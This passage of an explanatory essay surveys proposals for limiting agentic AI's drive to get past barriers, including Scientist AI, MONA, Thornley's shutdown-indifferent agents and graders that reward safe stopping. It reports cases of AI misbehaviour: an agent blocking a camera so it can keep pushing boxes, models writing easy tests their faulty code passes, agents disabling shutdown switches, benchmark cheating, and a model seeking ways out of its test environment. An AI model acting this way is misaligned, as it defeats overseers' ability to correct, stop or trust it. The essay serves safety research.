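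LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the safety case and claimed that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is about the predictor's honesty, and doesn't establish that a predictor trained this way would contain as much knowledge as a conventional model that cost the same. LawZero has not yet published such a comparison.

### Will agents outcompete tools?

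The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems confined to answering questions would lose to systems that act. The more obvious reason is economic. An AI that acts directly will be faster and cheaper than one that needs a person to read, approve and carry out every recommendation.

Branwen's other reason is more troubling for Bengio, because it implies that limiting a system's agency eventually limits its intelligence. Branwen argues that agents should also become better at answering questions, since learning and thinking involve actions too. A system can choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem, when to consult a database and what to store in memory. One that learns to make these choices well will end up more intelligent than one that passively receives its data.

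The economic prediction has held up well, since the leading companies now sell agents and train their models to use tools. Bengio made much the same point in 2023, describing competition as a route to rogue AI.

Bengio and colleagues answer the argument about intelligence by showing how Scientist AI could choose experiments without pursuing a goal in the world. It would estimate how much each experiment is likely to reduce uncertainty about the competing theories, and people would run the most informative ones. If two theories are equally probable, an experiment that is certain to tell them apart provides one bit of information, and one for which both predict the same result provides none. Scientist AI could also think for longer about hard questions by generating explanations and checking whether they make the answer more certain.

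This reply recovers some of the benefits Branwen attributes to agents, but it also brings back some of the risk, because a system that looks for the most informative experiment is searching over actions for a preferred result. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the system might propose tampering with the source of the information and would exclude such proposals from the search. Having people run the experiments is a further safeguard, but it reintroduces the delay that Branwen expects competitors to avoid.

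Another reply is that Scientist AI needn't compete with agents, because a company could keep its agent and use Scientist AI as a guardrail. But Bengio and colleagues hold that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent may find a way around it. If Branwen is right that agents will be more intelligent than non-agentic systems, that condition will become harder to meet. No one has trained a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models, so this part of the dispute is unresolved.

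### Looking less far ahead

An agent can be made to give less weight to future benefits. Suppose getting past a barrier would bring an agent a benefit worth 100, but only after 20 steps. If the agent discounts the future by 1% per step, the benefit is worth about 82 when it decides. If it discounts by 20% per step, the benefit is worth about 1.2, and a small risk of getting caught is enough to deter it. But the same discount applies to every permitted plan that takes 20 steps, so the agent becomes bad at long tasks. Discounting also doesn't protect a barrier that the agent can get past in one step for an immediate benefit.

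Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to keep the safety of a short horizon without losing so much foresight. Their method, described in *MONA* (2025), is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA credits it with

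rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is an overseer's judgement, made without waiting for the outcome, of how useful the action looks for the future. The overseer does the looking ahead, much as in Christiano's suggestion that a person could review a long project one step at a time.

One test of MONA used a camera as a barrier. In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, but its designers wanted only one box in the hole. The camera was meant to end the run when it detected the first box there. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to block the camera's view with one box and then push in the others. Blocking the camera earned no immediate reward, but training reinforced it because it led to more reward later. With MONA, later rewards no longer counted towards that step, and the overseer had no reason to approve it, so the agent learned to push in one box, as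 intended.

They also tested language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training encouraged it to write easy tests that its faulty code would pass, and MONA largely prevented this. In each case, MONA's agents earned less of the measured reward but did better at what the designers wanted.

Under MONA, training therefore doesn't reinforce getting past a barrier for the sake of what lies beyond it, which removes one step from the argument for circumvention. A model can still exploit a flaw if doing so is rewarded immediately or if the overseer mistakenly approves it, and a user can still give the finished model a long-term goal. How much performance the method sacrifices depends on how often the overseer marks down a good step. These experiments are also far simpler than the tasks on which companies now train agents, where an overseer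 would have to judge hours of specialised work.

### No preference about being switched off

Elliott Thornley objects to the coherence theorems on the grounds that a competent agent may have no preference between some options. He applies the same idea to agent design in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), where he proposes training agents that prefer better outcomes for any given length of operation but have no preference between different lengths.

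Suppose an agent will make 10 parts if people switch it off at noon and 20 if they leave it on until evening, and each is equally likely. It could disable the switch to guarantee that it runs until evening, but the time this takes would mean making one fewer part. An agent that maximises the expected number of parts will disable the switch, because 19 is more than the 15 it would otherwise expect. Thornley's agent compares outcomes only when the shutdown time is the same. Disabling the switch would leave it with 9 parts instead of 10 for noon, or 19 instead of 20 for evening. Both are worse, so it leaves the switch alone.

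As with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, a slight bonus for staying on needn't turn this lack of preference into a preference.

Thornley and colleagues train such an agent by having it face the same situation several times and reducing its reward each time it repeats a run length it has already chosen. They also score it against the best result possible at that length, so that longer runs don't get more reward just for being longer. If a repeated length gets 0.9 instead of 1, two long runs get 1.9 in total, while one long and one short get 2. The agent therefore does best by varying the length and performing well at each. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), simple agents trained this way in grid worlds learned to collect coins effectively while choosing fairly evenly between long and short runs.

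These results show that the training method can work, but in settings far simpler than a coding agent's. Performance fell only slightly in grid worlds. A practical drawback is that an agent that won't give up anything to stay on also has no reason of its own to protect itself from accidental or malicious shutdown, so its operators would have to protect it.

For security, the main limitation of Thornley's proposal is that it deals with only one barrier, shutdown. If a network block cuts the agent's output from 20 parts to 5 by evening, the agent has as much reason to get past the block as any other agent with the same goal. The proposal could stop the agent from resisting if people switch it off for trying.

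### Making it worthwhile to stop

After the Hugging Face incident, in which agents rarely gave up on seemingly impossible tasks, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completes a task as well as whether it does. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Unlike Bengio's proposal, this leaves the agent goal-directed but changes what counts as success. If a barrier blocks every permitted way to complete the task, the agent can still earn a reward by stopping safely or asking for clarification.

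The size of the reward for reporting a broken task affects when a model should stop working on it. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for solving a task and 0.5 for correctly reporting that it is broken, and can solve 40% of sound tasks. If it estimates a 22% chance that the task is broken, reporting has an expected value of 0.11 and carrying on has 0.31, so it should carry on. If further evidence raises the chance to 70%, reporting has an expected value of 0.35 and carrying on has 0.12, so it should stop and report.

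Cheating can upset this balance. If the model had a 60% chance of getting full reward by cheating undetected, cheating would be worth 0.6, more than either honest option. Rewarding safe stopping is therefore unlikely to work unless the graders also catch most of the cheating.

OpenAI wrote in August that it was incorporating many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models, but it gave no measurements of how well training for safe stopping worked or how it affected performance. The closest evidence comes from letting models opt out of a task, without any extra training. In *ImpossibleBench*, this greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 but reduced it much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

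Limiting goal-directedness will probably make models sometimes give up on problems they could have solved. Developers can reduce this on tasks they have broken on purpose, because they know when stopping is correct, but not on open research problems. The OpenAI model that kept looking for ways out of its test environment had also disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and no grader could have known beforehand whether it should keep working on that problem.
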